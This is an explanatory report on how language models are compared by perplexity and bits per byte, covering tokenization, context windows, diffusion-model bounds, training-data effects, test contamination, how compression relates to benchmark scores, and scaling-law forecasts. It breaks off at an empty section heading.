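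Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, trained one byte model and one token model, each with about 350 million parameters, on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. The token model's bits per byte were 4.9% lower on ordinary text and 9.3% lower on code. The byte model used fixed groups of four bytes, and Hwang and colleagues had also found fixed groups to be much worse than learned ones. Because the experiment used a single model size and one training run per model, it is only weak evidence about byte models in general.

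### How context changes a score

When evaluators cut a long text into separate blocks, the first predictions in each block are poor because the model has little context. With blocks of 1,024 tokens, the average token has only about 512 tokens before it. Evaluators can instead use a sliding window, moving the block forward by, say, 64 tokens at a time and scoring only the last 64. After the first block, every scored token has at least 960 tokens of context.

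This mattered in Parameter Golf, a contest OpenAI ran in spring 2026 for the lowest bits per byte on web text, with models that had to fit into 16 megabytes and train in ten minutes. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that switching to a sliding window lowered the score by 0.032 without any change to the model. That is about a fifth of the entire improvement during the contest, from 1.224 to 1.058, and more than twice the H-Net's lead over the token model. The test required 16 times as much computation with the sliding window.

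More context doesn't always help. Maliyawala and Lisal trained their token model on sequences of 512 tokens. Its vocabulary had only 8,000 tokens, each covering about two bytes of code, so 2,048 bytes of code came to around 1,150 tokens, over twice the training length. The table shows both models' bits per byte on code.

| Context | Byte model | Token model |
|---|---|---|
| The same for both, about 900 bytes on average | 0.656 | 0.600 |
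| Blocks of 2,048 bytes | 0.669 | 0.843 |

The token model clearly wins the first comparison and badly loses the second, although the models are the same in both. In a third test, each model received as much context as it had in training, about 1,870 bytes of code for the byte model and 900 for the token model, and the byte model led by 0.024.

The result for 2,048-byte blocks should not count, because nobody would use the token model that way. The equal-context test shows which model predicts better from the same information, while the full-context test shows which predicts better in normal use, where handling more text is a real advantage. Third parties comparing models should report both results, or at least say which test they used.

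Other details mattered less. When Maliyawala and Lisal added a separator at the start of each document so that both models could score the first byte, the difference between the models changed by at most 0.001.

Some Parameter Golf entries kept training the model on the test text during the test. The contest allowed this in a "score-first" form, in which the model may learn from a passage only after the evaluator has scored it. This is legitimate as compression, because a decompressor would already have decoded the passage and could learn from it in the same way. However, the score then depends on the updating procedure as well as the model, so it isn't comparable with the score of a fixed model.

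### Why diffusion models usually have only a bound

Most language models generate text from left to right, so a text's probability is the product of its token probabilities in that one order. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order, including several at a time. It can therefore produce the same text in many ways, and the text's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. Even if the model fills one blank at a time, it can produce a ten-token text in about 3.6 million different orders.

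A real text has too many possible orders to sum over, so researchers sample orders at random and average the number of bits needed to encode the text in each. This average is never lower than the true number of bits and is usually higher. Suppose a model gives a two-token text a probability of 1/4 if it fills in the left token first and 1/16 if it fills in the right token first, and both orders are equally likely. The true probability is the average of the two, 5/32, which corresponds to 2.68 bits. Averaging 2 bits and 4 bits instead gives 3 bits, which is 12% too high.

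Researchers call the result the evidence lower bound because it is a lower limit on the log-probability, which gives an upper limit on the loss. A comparison can therefore show that a diffusion model is better than a model whose loss is known exactly, but not that it is worse. If a diffusion model has a bound of 0.80 bits per byte and a left-to-right model has an exact loss of 0.85, the diffusion model is better at predicting that text. If its bound is 0.90, either model could be better.

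Opinions differ on how loose the bound is. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) describes it as tight in practice. *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) reports a much larger gap on a dataset of short passages than on one of longer documents, so the bound may be tight for some texts and loose for others.

*DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to avoid the bound. Leading diffusion models fill in blanks by a fixed rule, such as always filling the blank where the model is most confident, rather than at random. Under a fixed rule, only one order can produce a given text, so the sum has a single term. To calculate that term, an evaluator follows the rule from the beginning, inserts the true token at each step instead of a sampled one, and adds up the log-probabilities.

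On a set of web pages, a left-to-right model had a perplexity of 17.54. A diffusion model of matching size, data and compute had an exact perplexity of 21.86 and an upper bound of 22.98, so the bound accounted for about a fifth of the apparent gap and the rest was real. In a separate comparison, the bound implied that diffusion models need 16 times as much compute to match left-to-right models, but the exact calculation reduced this to 9 times.

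Even an exact score for a diffusion model depends on the rule for filling in the blanks, because the same network gives a text a different probability if it fills them in a different order. Turok and colleagues had the models fill one blank at a time when they measured perplexity, but a main attraction of diffusion models is that they can fill several at once and so write faster. When a model fills several blanks in one step, it chooses each token independently of the others, which will usually make its predictions worse. Reports of a diffusion model's score should therefore include the rule and speed people use when they actually run it.

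Lee and colleagues also trained diffusion models on bytes. These needed 34 times as much compute to reach 1.2 bits per byte as diffusion models trained on tokens. Lee and colleagues think bytes lose more of their meaning than tokens do when random parts of the surrounding text are missing. That is plausible, but both scores are bounds, and a looser bound for bytes could explain some of the difference.

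### The test text can decide the ranking

A model's training data affects its score far more than most choices of architecture do. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained the same 417-million-parameter Llama model separately on three datasets: FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational content), a version of the Pile without copyrighted material, and C4 (filtered web pages). The table shows each model's loss on four kinds of text after about 8 billion tokens of training.

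| Training data | Pile text | FineWeb-Edu text | RefinedWeb text | SlimPajama text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.89 | 2.90 | 3.74 | 3.72 |
| The Pile | 2.75 | 3.32 | 3.77 | 3.49 |
| C4 | 4.05 | 3.29 | 3.82 | 3.57 |

The model trained on the Pile has a loss 1.14 lower than the one trained on FineWeb-Edu when both are tested on Pile text, and 0.42 higher when both are tested on FineWeb-Edu text. Replacing the Llama architecture with Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at each earlier token, changed each of these losses by at most 0.13.

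Averaging over several texts helps, but the average depends on which texts are included. Over these four texts and C4, the Pile model averages 3.41 and the FineWeb-Edu model 3.58. Without the Pile text, the averages are about 3.57 and 3.50, so the FineWeb-Edu model has the lower one. The FineWeb-Edu model also has a lower average loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, 4.04 against 4.68, despite its worse average on the five texts.

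In 2023 the Allen Institute for AI published *Paloma*, a benchmark that measures perplexity separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, from individual Reddit forums to programming languages. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built it so that researchers could stop assuming that a model's score on one text carries over to others. They trained six models with a billion parameters each, which differed only in their training data. The model trained on C4 had a perplexity of up to 391,171 on a set of scientific papers from arXiv, but could have a perplexity of 14 on another collection of academic papers.

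A perplexity of 391,171 is worse than the roughly 50,000 the model would get by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability. The arXiv set contained a lot of LaTeX, the code scientists use to typeset formulas, and the filters that produced C4 had probably removed almost all similar text. The two sets cover similar subjects, so the difference reflects formatting far more than scientific knowledge.

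Magnusson and colleagues also found that a small part of the vocabulary accounts for much of the average loss. On one collection of websites, the most common 5% of tokens contributed about half of a model's total loss because they came up so often, even though each was easy to predict. A model can therefore lower its score noticeably by getting slightly better at common words, without learning anything new about a specialist subject.

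### How losses on different texts are related

A ranking on one text is much more informative if the models have the same training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues collected more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training, and plotted their losses on one text against their losses on another. For models with the same training data, the points lay close to a curve of the form

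$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

L_x and L_y are the losses on the two texts. E_x and E_y are the irreducible losses, which would remain even with unlimited model size and training. The constants K and κ describe how quickly the loss on the second text falls as the loss on the first falls. Better models lie further down the curve.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one thing at a time to see whether the models would move to a different curve:

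- New training data shifted the curve substantially. Even removing duplicates from the Pile moved it slightly.
- A different tokenizer made only a minor difference once the losses were in bits per byte.
- Changing the architecture from Llama or GPT to Mamba had a limited effect.
- Model size, context lengths from 1,024 to 3,076 tokens, and the settings of the training algorithm had almost no effect.

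Some models trained by another group did not fit the pattern for tokenizers. This may be because they used the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The result means that two models with the same training data and the same loss on one text will have similar losses on most others, whatever their architecture. This makes the comparisons between byte and token models more convincing, because the best ones used models trained on the same data. But models from different companies have different and usually secret training data, so they probably lie on different curves, and a lead on one text may not carry over to another. One remedy is to test on many kinds of text, as Ivanov did with nine datasets for open-weight models.

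The experiments covered fairly small models with conventional training. The curves may move closer together for the largest models, whose training data includes most of the public internet, but the study didn't test those models.

### Leaked test text

Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 Parameter Golf entries that scored below 0.9 bits per byte because they suspected the models had trained on leaked test text. The best verified score was 1.058, so those entries were easy to spot. A leak of 2% of a test text would be much harder to notice.

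To keep test text out of their training data, Magnusson and colleagues removed every document containing a paragraph that also appeared in Paloma. They ignored very short paragraphs, which can match by chance. They also did not filter code this way, because programs consist largely of short lines that recur in many programs. Any public test set of code has this weakness, since developers can't easily tell whether a matching line was copied or is a coincidence.

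Private text, such as the unpublished code that OpenAI uses, is less likely to leak into training data, but it can still resemble that data. A developer that adds more code to its training data will get a lower loss on held-out code, which is weak evidence that the model has improved at anything else.

### When researchers give up on a common test text

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran into this problem when they tried to find out how much pretraining progress came from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), they took a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2 and web pages linked from Reddit. They trained small models with combinations of these recipes and datasets, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs per model.

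Patel and Han decided they could not compare these models by their loss on a fixed text, because they were varying the training data. A test text from 2019, for instance, would have favoured the 2019 dataset. Instead, they used OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks with mostly multiple-choice questions. The scores were noisier than losses would have been, so they repeated training runs with different random starting points.

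At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, they attributed a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency to better data and a 3.7-fold gain to better model recipes. A 12-fold gain means that training on the old data would take 12 times as much compute to reach the same benchmark score. The two kinds of improvement were largely independent, as adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

Using benchmarks was reasonable, but it doesn't completely remove the bias. Some newer datasets are better because developers filtered for text found to improve model performance. If they judged performance by similar multiple-choice questions, part of the 12-fold gain could come from a closer match between the data and the test, which is a milder form of the same problem.

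Patel and Han also doubt that the ratio would hold for large models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit most from careful selection of data. Many improvements to model recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment with small models can't show.

### Post-trained models and closed services

These comparisons all require the evaluator to know the probability the model assigns to every token in the test text. Outsiders generally can't get these probabilities for the most capable commercial models. Companies sell access to models whose probabilities post-training has shifted away from those of ordinary documents, and they seldom release the base models. Many services also return only the generated text, without token probabilities.

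Estimating the probabilities by repeated sampling would be impractical. The first "unic" in Skeptric's passage, for example, has a probability of 0.04%, so an evaluator would have to sample about 2,500 continuations at that position to see it once on average, and a proper test text has a million positions or more. A service that lists only the few most likely tokens is not enough either, because the surprising tokens that add the most to the loss are the most likely to be missing from the list.

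Models that write a hidden chain of thought before they answer are also difficult to compare by bits per byte. The probability that such a model produces a given text is a sum over every chain of thought that could have preceded it, which is as impossible to calculate as the sum over orders in a diffusion model.

Even a service that provides probabilities may stop doing so. Magnusson and colleagues pointed out that the language-modelling tests in HELM, an earlier benchmark, relied on companies' services and might not remain reproducible for some models. In practice, outsiders can measure models with public weights but depend on developers' published figures for the rest.

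### What a fair comparison requires

Magnusson and colleagues drew up five rules for comparing perplexities, covering leaked text, the order of training data, sample size, vocabulary and the format of the test. They recommended giving all models the same vocabulary where possible and using bits per byte otherwise. Their rules suit researchers who train their own models. For finished models from different developers, a fair comparison would have to meet these conditions:

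1. The evaluator scores base models that stay fixed during the test, and divides each model's total loss by the bytes of the text it actually scored.
2. Every model gets the same preceding text, within the length it can handle. A second test can give each model its full context.
3. The scores are exact probabilities. If one is only a bound, the evaluator says so and does not count a higher bound as a defeat.
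4. The test covers many kinds of text and reports each one separately, including some that no developer is likely to have favoured in training.
5. The text is new or private, and developers check their training data for copies of it.
6. The sample is large enough for the differences at stake. Magnusson and colleagues aimed for a million tokens per source and 100,000 for each narrower kind of text. Maliyawala and Lisal estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test documents and recalculating the difference between their models.
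7. If the aim is to compare architectures, the models also share their training data, and the evaluator states whether they had equal compute or equal numbers of parameters.

Researchers who train both models themselves can meet all seven conditions, and for them a difference of 1% or 2% can be meaningful. When the models come from different companies, the fourth and fifth conditions are the hardest to meet. A small lead in such a comparison could easily come from the training data, but a large lead on every kind of text would be hard to explain that way.

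## How closely does text compression track benchmark scores?

Text compression tracks benchmark scores closely when the models differ widely in ability. In studies of dozens of base models, those that need fewer bits to encode new text usually have higher average scores. The correlation is much weaker among models with similar losses, where a difference of 0.01 bits per byte is poor evidence of which model will score higher. Average loss can also miss differences in abilities that affect few tokens, such as finding a fact many pages back. Measuring loss on text that resembles the task helps with some of these problems.

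### Compressing images and sound

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested language models as compressors of text, images and speech. They cut a gigabyte of each into 2,048-byte pieces and calculated how small each model could make them. Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model trained mainly on text, reduced the images to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a standard image format. It reduced the speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC, a standard audio format. These figures exclude the size of the model.

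The result shows that a language model can pick up patterns in unfamiliar data from a short stretch of context. It doesn't show that Chinchilla could describe the pictures or transcribe the speech. A model can save many bits on a recording just by predicting that a sound wave will continue smoothly. Delétang and colleagues did not compare compression with performance on tasks.

Their smaller models, trained only on Wikipedia, also show that better compression of one kind of data need not carry over to another. Increasing model size from 800,000 to 3.2 million parameters reduced compressed Wikipedia text from 21.7% to 17.0% of its original size, but increased compressed images from 185% to 216% of theirs.

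### The 2024 study of 31 models

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 31 public base models, including the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, for a link between text compression and intelligence, which they measured as the average score on 12 benchmarks. For each of three skills, they chose a related kind of text and measured bits per character, which for English nearly equals bits per byte.

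| Skill | Test text | Benchmarks | Correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | 5 | −0.935 | 1.9 points |
| Coding | Python code from GitHub | 3 | −0.937 | 4.0 points |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers from arXiv | 4 | −0.953 | 3.1 points |

A correlation of −1 would mean the models lay exactly on a straight line, with scores rising as bits per character fell. The typical error is how far a model's score tends to be from that line. With all three skills combined, the correlation was −0.93 and the typical error was 3.1 points.

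Huang and colleagues used the newest text available, from June to October 2023, to reduce the risk that the models had trained on it. They gave every model the same short context of 1,900 tokens because the benchmark questions were also short. The text sample was large enough that drawing different web pages changed a model's result by only about 0.002 bits per character.

Huang and colleagues also looked for models that had trained on the benchmark questions. For each question, they averaged the loss on the 20% of tokens to which a model gave the lowest probability. An unusually low average suggests that the model trained on the question. Three Qwen models showed signs of this on two mathematics benchmarks, so they were left out of the mathematics correlation. This was reasonable, but all three had scored above the line, so leaving them out also made the fit look better. DeepSeek's coding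 models scored above the line too. Huang and colleagues suspected task-specific training data but could not check, and kept those models in.

On a straight line fitted to the published figures for knowledge and common sense, scores rise by about 1.4 points for each reduction of 0.01 bits per character. The typical error of 1.9 points therefore equals the expected effect of a difference of about 0.014 bits per character.

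Huang and colleagues called the linear relationship "a universal principle". That claim was too strong for a study of base models on short tasks, and they acknowledged that the relationship might not hold for long contexts or for poorly trained models.

### What later studies found

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) also found a close relationship in newer models. The study tested 80 base models on 7,000 samples of text from July 2026. The best, Google's Gemma 4 31B, averaged 0.48 bits per byte. Bits per byte on scientific papers and code had a rank correlation of −0.884 with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so it doesn't require a linear relationship.

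Evidence that the relationship is linear has been less consistent. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found no clear correlation when they repeated the coding comparison with several newer models. They suspected that the benchmarks were too narrow and that some base models lost points for the format of their answers. StarCoder2-3B, for example, gave 136 blank answers on one benchmark.

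They therefore trained every model briefly on 4,995 examples of correctly formatted answers, which cut StarCoder2-3B's blanks to one. They also added tests of repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several programming languages. The correlation between bits per character and the logarithm of the average score was then −0.956.

On a logarithmic curve like this, equal reductions in bits multiply the score by the same factor. If a reduction of 0.05 bits per character raised a score from 20% to 30%, the next 0.05 would raise it to 45%. The curve has to flatten eventually because no score can exceed 100%. Over a short range, it is hard to distinguish from a straight line. The fit was worse for individual tasks, especially code repair, and for the database language SQL. Xuyang and colleagues concluded that bits per character could not yet predict benchmark scores accurately.

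### Why the correlation is weaker among similar models

Larger models trained on more data usually improve at both compression and benchmarks. This alone can produce a high correlation across all models, even if compression doesn't predict which models of the same size score higher on benchmarks. The invented numbers below show an extreme case.

| Models | Bits per byte | Benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
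| Three small models | 0.81, 0.80, 0.79 | 30, 33, 30 |
| Three medium models | 0.71, 0.70, 0.69 | 50, 47, 50 |
| Three large models | 0.61, 0.60, 0.59 | 68, 71, 68 |

The correlation between bits per byte and benchmark scores is −0.99 across all nine models but zero within each group of three. Someone who knew only the bits per byte could easily tell a small model from a large one, but not which large model was best.

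Real models are somewhere in between. In Huang and colleagues' figures for knowledge and common sense, the correlation is −0.81 among the seven smallest models but only −0.31 among the six largest. That second number is weak evidence against compression, because the six models' scores differ by at most 2.2 points, and a change in the wording of the prompts can shift a score by about 2 points. The coding results contain differences that are much too large to explain this way:

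| Model | Bits per character of Python | Average coding score |
|---|---|---|
| Jamba 52B | 0.244 | 35.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.262 | 46.6 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.266 | 38.7 |
| Code Llama 7B | 0.268 | 32.7 |

DeepSeek-Coder and Code Llama differ by 0.006 bits per character and 13.9 points. Jamba compresses Python better than DeepSeek-Coder but scores 11.5 points lower.

Tan and colleagues found that a curve based only on the number of parameters explained 91.5% of the variation in compression among their 80 models. They did not report how well compression predicts MMLU accuracy among models of equal size, so model size may account for much of their correlation of −0.884.

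They did remove the effect of size when they compared different kinds of text. Models that were unusually good at compressing code for their size also tended to be good at compressing scientific papers, with a correlation of 0.84, but the correlation between code and news was −0.015. A single average therefore combines at least two partly separate strengths. For example, the 7.2-billion-parameter RWKV7 model compresses English fiction better than Qwen3.5 9B (0.78 bits per byte versus 0.81) but compresses C++ code worse (0.31 versus 0.29).

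Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can also change separately from loss because it depends only on which answer the model gives the highest probability. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 4% and the most likely wrong answer 3%. If both probabilities halve, the loss on the right answer rises by one bit, but the model still chooses correctly. If only the right answer's probability halves, the loss rises by the same amount and the model gets the question wrong.

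*Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) reports that, among models whose parameters had been compressed to save memory, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from 0.77 on HellaSwag, where the model chooses a sensible continuation, to 0.20 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) reports that on financial tasks, perplexity on Wikipedia text correctly ranked several compressed models by how much they had lost at classification, but not by how much they had lost at numerical questions. One compression method preserved much of the model's ability to classify while its numerical ability largely collapsed, a difference that a single perplexity figure could not show.

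### Compression relative to computing cost

Since larger models usually compress better, a developer may want to know which model compresses best for its computing cost. Yuan and colleagues proposed a measure called information capacity:

$$\text{information capacity} = \frac{C-\ell+b}{\log_2 N}$$

C is the average size of the text covered by one token and ℓ is the loss per token, both in bits, so C − ℓ is the space saved per token. N is the number of floating-point operations the model uses per token. The constant b, which is −24 for the main mix of texts, makes models of different sizes from the same family score about the same.

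For Qwen3 8B, C is 33.80, ℓ is 2.868 and N is about 15.4 billion. The numerator is 6.93 and the denominator is 33.8, so the information capacity is 0.205. The table compares Qwen3 8B with two models of similar size. Its bits per byte values are calculated from C and ℓ.

| Model | C | ℓ | Bits per byte | Information capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B | 34.82 | 3.027 | 0.695 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.80 | 2.868 | 0.679 | 0.205 |
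| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.84 | 2.822 | 0.687 | 0.178 |

GLM-4 has the worst bits per byte of the three but the best information capacity, because b cancels most of the text size. GLM-4's tokens cover only 3% more text than Qwen3's, but this adds about one bit to a numerator of only seven. Across the models Yuan and colleagues tested, information capacity correlated at more than 0.98 with the amount of text per token.

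Yuan and colleagues included the tokenizer in information capacity because longer tokens save computation. But the tokenizer's weight depends on a constant they chose for a different purpose, so information capacity is a poor way to judge which of two models with different tokenizers is more capable.

The score is more useful within a model family. Yuan and colleagues compared an ordinary Qwen1.5 model of 14 billion parameters with a mixture-of-experts version that has a similar number of parameters but uses only 2.7 billion for each token. The mixture-of-experts model had a slightly lower loss, 2.895 bits against 2.944, with less than a fifth of the computation. Because the score is nearly constant within a family, they could also estimate one Qwen3 model's loss from another's to within 3%.

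Across 52 models and five datasets, the ranking of model families depended heavily on the text. Llama 3 came third of eleven families on English PDFs but last on Chinese web pages, while Qwen3 came first on code but eighth on the English PDFs.

### Can models with the same loss have different abilities?

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models that had almost identical losses but performed differently on tasks. They generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss, and trained models until their losses were close to it. The models filled in blanks using the text on both sides. To test a model, the researchers usually trained a simple classifier to predict an answer, such as the grammatical role of part of a sentence, from the model's internal activity.

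The table shows results for text from an artificial grammar. The second row is a model trained both to predict well and to make its internal activity less useful for other tasks. The third row is an imaginary model that stores the exact probabilities in a lookup table.

| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training against usefulness | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
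| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table predicts best but does worst on both tasks. Task performance also differed among ordinarily trained models with almost the same loss, with larger ones scoring 2.0 to 6.9 points higher, depending on the dataset. Models kept improving at the tasks when training continued after the loss had stopped falling.

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that many settings of a model's parameters give the same loss, and the randomness in training gradually pushes the model towards "flatter" ones, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. They argue that flatter settings tend to involve general rules rather than memorised cases. In a language of matching brackets, for example, a model can fill in a missing bracket by counting the others or by memorising sentences, and they proved that counting is the flattest solution.

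These experiments show that loss doesn't fully determine what a model has learned internally, which matters when developers train it further. They are weaker evidence about models that people use by prompting, because two models that give the same probabilities to every possible text will produce the same answers even if they differ internally. Real models are also much further from the lowest possible loss than the models in these experiments, so two of them can have the same average loss while making different mistakes.

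The model's architecture can also matter. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a deep, narrow transformer did better on tasks than a wide, shallow one with the same pretraining loss. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one could change with model size. A comparison of small models may therefore favour an architecture that would do worse at a larger size.

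*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes instead, based on the work of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities if their pretraining data is the same. This is a good rule of thumb for ordinary training, and Liu and colleagues' most extreme cases involved models that nobody would build for practical use. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues mostly compared losses on different texts, and similar losses do not guarantee similar accuracy. Models from different companies are also rarely trained on the same data.

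### Abilities that depend on distant text

Loss is least informative about how well models use long documents. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that the perplexities of three models built for long contexts did not match their results on most question-answering and summarising tasks. Llama 2, which could handle only 4,096 tokens, had a perplexity comparable to theirs. *Giraffe* (2023) reports that perplexity also ranked models differently from tests of finding information in a long text.

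A likely reason is that most words are fairly predictable from the preceding few sentences. Suppose only 20 tokens in a 10,000-token document depend on distant text, such as a name on the first page. Model A uses that text and gives each of the 20 tokens a probability of 1/2, or 1 bit. Model B fails to use it and gives each a probability of 1/1,024, or 10 bits. The difference totals 180 bits. That is only 0.018 bits per token, or 0.0045 bits per byte if each token covers four bytes. The models therefore have almost the same bits per byte, even though only Model A can answer questions about the first page.

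LongPPL, a measure that Fang and others introduced in 2025, scores only the tokens that benefit from distant text. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) explains how it finds them. A reference model predicts each token twice, once with the full document as context and once with only a short piece of it. If ℓ_full and ℓ_short are the two losses, the key tokens K are those that satisfy

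$$\ell_{\text{short}}-\ell_{\text{full}} > \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \ell_{\text{full}} < \beta$$

The first condition selects tokens that become much easier to predict with the full context. The second removes tokens that remain hard anyway. LongPPL is the perplexity of the model under test on the remaining tokens:

$$\text{LongPPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{t\in K}\ell_t\right)$$

In the invented example, model A would have a LongPPL of 2 and model B a LongPPL of 1,024. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), LongPPL correlates strongly with performance on long-context tasks, but ordinary perplexity does not.

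LongPPL's choice of tokens depends on the reference model, and its results are often unstable for documents with fewer than ten key tokens. It also offers no advantage on short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared different ways of writing out reasoning and found a rank correlation of 0.82 for ordinary perplexity, but only 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL.

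More than a few tokens benefit from distant text. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that doubling the context made more than 40% of tokens easier to predict in almost all settings. Many of these improvements may be small, so a few tokens could still account for most of the practical difference between models.

A simpler check is to report loss separately for different positions in a document. Tan and colleagues did this for scientific papers. They found that RWKV7, which keeps a running summary of the text, was 0.005 bits per byte better than Qwen3 8B between the first and second kilobyte, but 0.029 worse between kilobytes 16 and 32.

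Another proposal is to replace the average loss with the median. *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) argues that a small number of tokens with very high losses can dominate the average, so the median is sometimes a better measure of a model's quality. This could help when the high losses come from typing errors or random strings. But it would make the long-document problem worse, because model B's 20 failures would not affect the median.

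### Choosing text that resembles the task

Huang and colleagues found that compression tracks benchmark scores more closely when the text resembles the task. Correlations were much weaker when they compared mathematics scores with compression of general web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. Even a smaller mismatch weakened the correlation. MMLU draws on exams and textbooks, and its scores had a correlation of −0.890 with compression of web pages, compared with −0.930 for textbooks. For mathematics problems that models solved by writing programs, compression of a mixture of code and mathematics papers tracked scores more closely than compression of either alone.

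Researchers can also search for suitable text automatically. *Perplexity correlations*, a method for choosing training data, measures many existing models' losses on text from different websites. It then selects the websites where low loss correlates most strongly with high scores on a chosen benchmark. If the correlation reflects something useful in the text, training on that text should improve a new model's score.

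Selecting pretraining data by perplexity correlations has had mixed results. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024) reports that the method beat random selection on seven of eight tasks in its larger experiment, even though the selected data contained more repetition. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) tested models with one billion parameters. On twelve of its tasks, perplexity correlations beat random selection on six, did worse on five and tied on one. A related method, PreSelect, did better, with 71.5% accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, compared with 64.8% for random selection and 63.7% for perplexity correlations.

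The text that most closely matches a benchmark is the benchmark's own. Researchers can measure a model's bits per byte on the correct answers instead of counting how many it gets right. This shows gradual progress that accuracy misses, since a model may assign increasing probability to the right answer long before that answer becomes its first choice. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes that accuracy on a single task varies considerably during training, especially for small models, and that bits per byte and averages over several tasks are often more reliable.

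But the closer the text is to the benchmark, the more the measurement shares the benchmark's weaknesses. If a model has trained on the questions, its loss on the answers will be misleadingly low. A good result on one test also may not carry over to other tasks. When researchers choose a text because existing models' loss on it correlates with their benchmark scores, the correlation could be a coincidence or could disappear in models with different training data. Researchers can check for this by choosing the text with one group of models and testing the correlation on another.

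## Can task performance be forecast from loss before a model is trained?

Developers can forecast a model's loss well before they train it, often to within 1%. Forecasts of task performance are less reliable. Average scores over many benchmarks are often predictable, and so are scores on some individual benchmarks, but other forecasts have missed by ten points or more. A larger model may also have an ability that was not detectable in small models.

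Researchers usually forecast task performance in two steps. They first train small models and fit a scaling law to their losses to predict a larger model's loss. They then use a second curve to convert that loss into a task score.

### From compute to loss

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a team that included Jared Kaplan described how loss falls smoothly as model size, training data and computing power grow. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula that most later work uses:

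$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the small models. If α is 0.2, for example, each tenfold increase in parameters makes the second term 37% smaller.

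Training takes about six floating-point operations per parameter per token, so the compute is C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed budget, a larger model therefore gets fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and minimising the loss gives the best balance:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Hoffmann and colleagues found that α and β are roughly equal, which means developers should double the data whenever they double the model's size. In practice this comes to about 20 tokens per parameter. The 2020 study had favoured larger models with less training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the difference to the 2020 study's reliance on the early part of training runs. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla 70B with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, over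 7 points more than Gopher.

If N and D grow at the same rate, each is proportional to the square root of C, and the formula reduces to a curve in compute alone. OpenAI used such a curve to forecast GPT-4's loss, L(C) = aC^b + c, where b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. The loss was measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase that was not in the training data. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the curve to models that used up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. It made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the forecast.

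Many developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter (about 290 for Llama 2 7B), because small models are cheaper to run. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) tested whether loss is still predictable in such cases. Using experiments with 300 times less compute, they forecast the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter, to within 0.7%. Extra tokens per parameter raised the loss at a given amount of compute, but as compute grew, the reducible loss still fell at about the same rate.

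### From loss to task score

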